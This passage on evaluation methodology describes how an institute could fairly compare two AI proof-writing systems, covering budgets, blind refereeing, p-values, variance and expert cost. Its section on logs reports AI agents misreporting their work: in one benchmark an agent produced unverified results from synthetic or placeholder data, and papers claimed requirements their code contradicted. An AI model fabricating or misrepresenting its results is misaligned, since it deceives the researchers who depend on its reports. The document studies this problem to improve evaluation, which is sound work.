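The budget of $200 and 24 hours per question includes internal checks and failed calls. A run ends when the system submits a proof, abstains or reaches a limit, and nobody may extend it. Kirgis and colleagues extended their deadline after the agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated a weak reject. They wanted to see the best the agents could do, which is reasonable in a study of what is possible. In a comparison, an extension granted after seeing drafts would favour whichever system needed it.

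People may restart a run after an outage but may not comment on its content. Anyone who understands the question has to stay away from the drafts. Otherwise, staff would tend to help the runs that looked promising. The institute summarises what people did in an interaction card. Before the test, each company may spend one day configuring its system on the same five practice questions, since a poor configuration could make a good system look weak.

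### Judging and publishing

Two referees read each proof, and if they disagree, a third decides. The same referees grade both systems' answers to a question, so a strict referee affects both equally. They see every proof in the same typeface and under a random name. To learn how often referees reject correct work, the institute mixes in eight of the contributors' own proofs. It also asks about conflicts of interest. Abouzaid and colleagues required their contributors to avoid jobs and consulting for AI companies for about half a year. Jiang, Liang and colleagues discuss First Proof's results in a survey and disclose that nine of the survey's authors had developed or led one of the tested systems.

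Referees score correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof reports that in its third batch, nine of ProofCouncil's ten answers were correct but a third of its answers received negative average scores for exposition, a difference that a combined score would have hidden.

The institute also decides beforehand how to count runs that produce no proof. In one part of *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026), a test of AI code review, 7 of 24 runs returned nothing. The test's error rate is the number of wrong claims divided by all claims, so an empty run can't raise it. Suppose Alder submits 35 proofs, of which 24 are right, and Birch submits 20, of which 14 are right. Alder has solved 60% of the 40 questions and Birch 35%, but 69% of Alder's proofs are right, compared with 70% of Birch's. If the institute had not chosen the main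 measure in advance, both companies could truthfully advertise a good result.

Finally, the institute publishes the questions, proofs, logs, costs and referee reports. Kirgis and colleagues had to withhold the detailed logs of one of their two studies because the original paper was still unpublished, so the institute agrees on a release date with its contributors before the test.

Logs matter because a finished paper can misrepresent the work behind it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describe AstaBench, a set of tests for scientific agents. In 16% of its assessments, a paper appeared to meet a requirement but its code or other files contradicted it. In MLR-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, Claude Code produced unverified results from synthetic or placeholder data in eight of ten tasks.

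### The record on one page

The institute's summary might look like this. Every entry is invented.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | One system produces acceptable proofs more often than the other, under the conditions below |
| Tasks | 40 unpublished combinatorics questions, drawn at random from 61; known proofs of at most 8 pages |
| Difficulty | Contributors needed from 2 days to 5 months |
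| Systems | Alder 3.2 and Birch 7, each in its own harness at high effort; model versions and code attached |
| Tools and network | Python, Lean and the open web; copies of all pages saved |
| Starting memory | Empty, reset before every run |
| Budget | 24 hours and $200 per question, at list prices on the first day |
| Stopping rule | Submission, abstention or limit; no extensions |
| Attempts | One scored run per question; a second, unscored run on ten questions |
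| Human intervention | Two restarts after outages; no comments on content |
| Validation | Two blind referees per proof, a third for nine disagreements; 7 of 8 human proofs passed |
| Failed runs | Limits and harness crashes count as failures; runs hit by outages start again |
| Alder's results | 24 right, 11 wrong, 3 abstentions, 2 out of budget |
| Birch's results | 14 right, 6 wrong, 15 abstentions, 5 out of budget |
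| Comparison | Both solved 12, only Alder 12, only Birch 2, neither 14; p = 0.013 |
| Variation between runs | The verdict changed in 5 of 20 repeated runs |
| Cost | $8,600 for the scored runs; 77 proofs to read, about 120 expert-days |
| Conflicts of interest | One referee had advised Birch's company and was replaced |
| Records | Questions, proofs, logs and referee reports public from 1 June |

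Together the two systems solved 26 questions, but neither solved all 26 alone. Jiang, Liang and colleagues make the same point about First Proof's second batch, where seven of ten problems received a pass from at least one of four systems. To get 26 right answers, the institute would have to run both systems and work out which proofs to trust.

### How existing proposals compare

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues recommend that evaluators report the task and the intended claim, the inputs and data version, the evaluator and scoring, the sample and unit of analysis, and the conditions under which the result applies. For complete research systems, they also recommend reporting the starting assistance, the resources used, and both successful and failed runs. The institute's record follows this advice closely and adds separate fields for memory and human intervention, which can change a result even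 when the task and scoring stay the same.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, published by a Princeton-led group in 2025, compares agents across many benchmarks. It runs combinations of model and harness on shared infrastructure, reports cost beside accuracy and examines the agents' logs. This makes large comparisons easier to repeat. But its tasks come from existing benchmarks, so an evaluator who wants to use unpublished research questions still has to find the questions and the referees.

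The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, also from 2025, is used to check the quality of a benchmark: whether a task requires the ability it is meant to test, whether successes are graded correctly, and whether the benchmark's makers report its weaknesses. Its creators found, for example, that a customer-service test counted some empty responses as successes. The checklist is much less about setting up the systems being compared, so an evaluator could apply it to the institute's questions and grading before running anything.

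Luo argues that a fair comparison has to freeze the task and data, the model and budget, the tools and network access, the evaluator, and the treatment of failures. Luo doesn't test what happens when any of these varies, but the list is still a good minimum. It leaves out starting memory and human intervention, although Luo mentions intervention elsewhere as a reason why systems are hard to compare. In a comparison of products, Alder and Birch may still use different models, as long as neither model changes during the test.

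### Ten problems are very few

In First Proof's third batch, ProofCouncil solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. To judge how strong this evidence is, an evaluator can set aside the problems that both systems solved or both missed, which favour neither. If the systems were equally good, each remaining problem would be like a coin toss. The *p-value* is the chance that these tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed result, in either direction.

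The p-value depends on whether Astra solved the one problem that ProofCouncil missed. If it didn't, two problems separate the systems and both favour ProofCouncil. If each system were equally likely to win each problem, both problems would go to the same system half the time, so p = 0.5. If Astra did solve it, four problems separate the systems and ProofCouncil leads three to one. Under the same assumption, a split at least that uneven would occur in 10 of 16 cases, so p = 0.625. Neither p-value is close to the conventional threshold of 0.05.

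More problems with the same rate of difference would give these p-values:

| Problems | All differences favour one system | Differences split three to one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 to 0, p = 0.5 | 3 to 1, p = 0.625 |
| 20 | 4 to 0, p = 0.125 | 6 to 2, p = 0.29 |
| 30 | 6 to 0, p = 0.03 | 9 to 3, p = 0.15 |
| 40 | 8 to 0, p = 0.008 | 12 to 4, p = 0.08 |
| 50 | 10 to 0, p = 0.002 | 15 to 5, p = 0.04 |

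So about 30 problems are enough only if every difference favors the same system, and otherwise it takes about 50. Even these numbers are too low for a reliable test, because a new sample won't reproduce the rate exactly. If one system really solves an extra 20% of problems and never does worse, a test with 30 problems would miss the threshold about 43% of the time. With 40 problems, that chance falls to about 16%, which is why the institute uses 40. If the differences go both ways, the test would need roughly twice as many problems for the same reliability.

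A high p-value doesn't show that two systems are equally good, either. A result of nine against seven is consistent with a large advantage for ProofCouncil, a small one or none. The institute's comparison, with twelve differences favouring Alder and two favouring Birch, is much more informative. The estimated advantage is 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 42. Alder is probably better on questions of this kind, but the institute can't tell whether it is slightly or far better.

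These calculations assume independent questions. If the 40 questions had come from ten papers, four from each, and results within a paper had a correlation of 0.3, they would provide only as much information about a system's score as 21 independent questions. This is why the institute takes at most one question from each paper. *We Fixed the Scorer First* reports that its main result no longer held once it corrected for this kind of clustering.

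A few doubtful verdicts can also affect whether a result is statistically significant. When *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* removed cases with flawed answer keys, every main comparison kept the same direction, but two differences for one model were no longer statistically significant, although they were still 45 and 47 points. The institute can check for this effect by repeating its analysis without the nine proofs on which the first two referees disagreed.

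### More runs or more questions?

A system's score varies for two reasons. The same system may solve a question today and fail on it tomorrow, and a different set of questions may be easier or harder. If an evaluator runs a system r times on each of n questions, the variance of its average score is

σ²(questions)/n + σ²(runs)/(nr)

The first term comes from differences between questions and the second from chance within a question. Extra runs reduce only the second term.

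The institute can estimate both terms from its repeated runs. If a system solves a question with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance between runs. The verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, or 25%, so the variance between runs is about 0.125. The total variance of a single result, averaged over the two systems, is about 0.234, which leaves 0.109 for differences between questions. These estimates are rough because there were only 20 repeated runs, but the institute can use them to compare what different designs would achieve.

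| Design for one system | Runs | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 questions, one run each | 40 | 7.6 points |
| 40 questions, two runs each | 80 | 6.5 points |
| 80 questions, one run each | 80 | 5.4 points |
| 10 questions, eight runs each | 80 | 11.2 points |

To support a claim about combinatorics questions in general, the institute should spend its money on new questions. Repeating ten questions eight times gives the least certain answer, even with twice as many runs as the original design. If the claim covers only those ten questions, the first term disappears and the standard error falls to about 4 points.

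Published error bars often cover only one kind of variation. Luo quotes a score of 16.9% for o1-preview on MLE-bench, with a standard error of 1.1 points over 16 repetitions of the same 75 competitions. That error reflects only the variation between repetitions. If the 75 competitions were a random sample, the standard error for competitions in general could be as high as 4.3 points.

### What makes the protocol hard to follow

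Expert time is the largest cost. In First Proof's second batch, 30 referees met for two days to grade 39 solutions, or about 1.5 expert-days per solution. At that rate, grading the institute's 77 proofs would take almost 120 expert-days. If an expert-day costs $800, that is about $95,000, while model use for all 100 runs would cost at most $20,000. The institute could save time by letting one referee reject any proof with an obvious fatal error, so that a second referee reads only the rest.

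Companies may also refuse to hand over their harnesses. First Proof can run every system itself because it requires entrants to release their code. If Alder runs only on its company's servers, the institute can record its inputs and outputs but can't rule out undisclosed changes or human help.

As a compromise, an independent inspector could examine the code in confidence and publish a digital fingerprint of it, so that anyone given access later could confirm it was the same version. Other researchers still couldn't study why the harness worked, so the institute could make claims about the product as sold but not about its design.

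Models can change during a long test. If each run took six days, as in the shadow evaluations, running 40 questions in sequence would take eight months, and the companies would probably have replaced both systems by then. The institute can avoid this by running the questions in parallel, if the companies allow enough simultaneous use. Otherwise, it can repeat a few of the first questions at the end and check whether the results have changed.

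The same difficulty affects a series of tests. Abram notes that one month's papers may be harder than another's, so a higher score on a later batch doesn't prove that systems have improved. First Proof could have run June's version of ProofCouncil on October's problems to separate the effect of better systems from that of different problems. This comparison is possible only while the old models remain available.

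### A few deep studies or many short ones?

With a fixed amount of expert time, an evaluator has to choose between studying a few long projects closely and grading many short tasks. The shadow evaluations are at one extreme, with only two questions. At the other extreme, *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on randomly sampled conjectures. It also describes Benchmarks in Leipzig, a set of 100 research-level questions with definite answers, from 49 mathematicians.

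Deep studies have small samples, but they cover parts of research that short tasks leave out, and their logs can help evaluators find where a project went wrong. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents respond to criticism by adding caveats, which they would have missed if they had only counted correct answers. Even a few failures can count against a strong claim. A system that succeeded on 78% of questions like those in a deep study would fail on two in a row less than 5% of the time. Two failures are therefore good evidence against a claim of high reliability if the questions are typical, but they are compatible with a success rate of 50%.

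The case for many short tasks is that only they can measure how often something happens. They also make the result less dependent on the evaluators' taste, because no single question or referee has much influence. However, a larger sample doesn't make the tasks more like research. A thousand ten-minute problems would give a very precise estimate of success on such problems, but the systems' ranking might still reverse on tasks that take a week.

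| Claim | A few deep studies | Many short tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do this kind of work at least once | Yes, if one succeeds | Yes, for short work |
| The system succeeds at a certain rate | Only very roughly | Yes, for similar tasks |
| One system is better than another | Only if the difference is very large | Yes, for similar tasks |
| The system fails for a particular reason | Yes, as a hypothesis supported by logs | Only if the test isolates that reason |
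| The system can manage a long project | Yes, for the projects studied | No |

The two designs can also support each other. A deep study might suggest that agents give up their plans too early, and a larger test could then count how often this happens. In that test, the evaluator could give agents several approaches to a problem, make the first one look promising but fail later, and record whether they return to the others.

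The institute's choice depends on how its mathematicians would use the system. If they mainly want proofs of lemmas, the 40-question test is close to their work. If they want to hand over whole projects, they would learn more from longer studies. Suppose each project takes five expert-days per system to set up and review. The same 120 expert-days would then cover 12 projects. With $3,000 for each run, as in the shadow evaluations, model use would cost up to $72,000. To reach the conventional threshold, one system would have to succeed on at least six projects where the other failed, and never do worse. The institute could detect only a very large difference between Alder and Birch, but it would have detailed records of how each one handled a long project.
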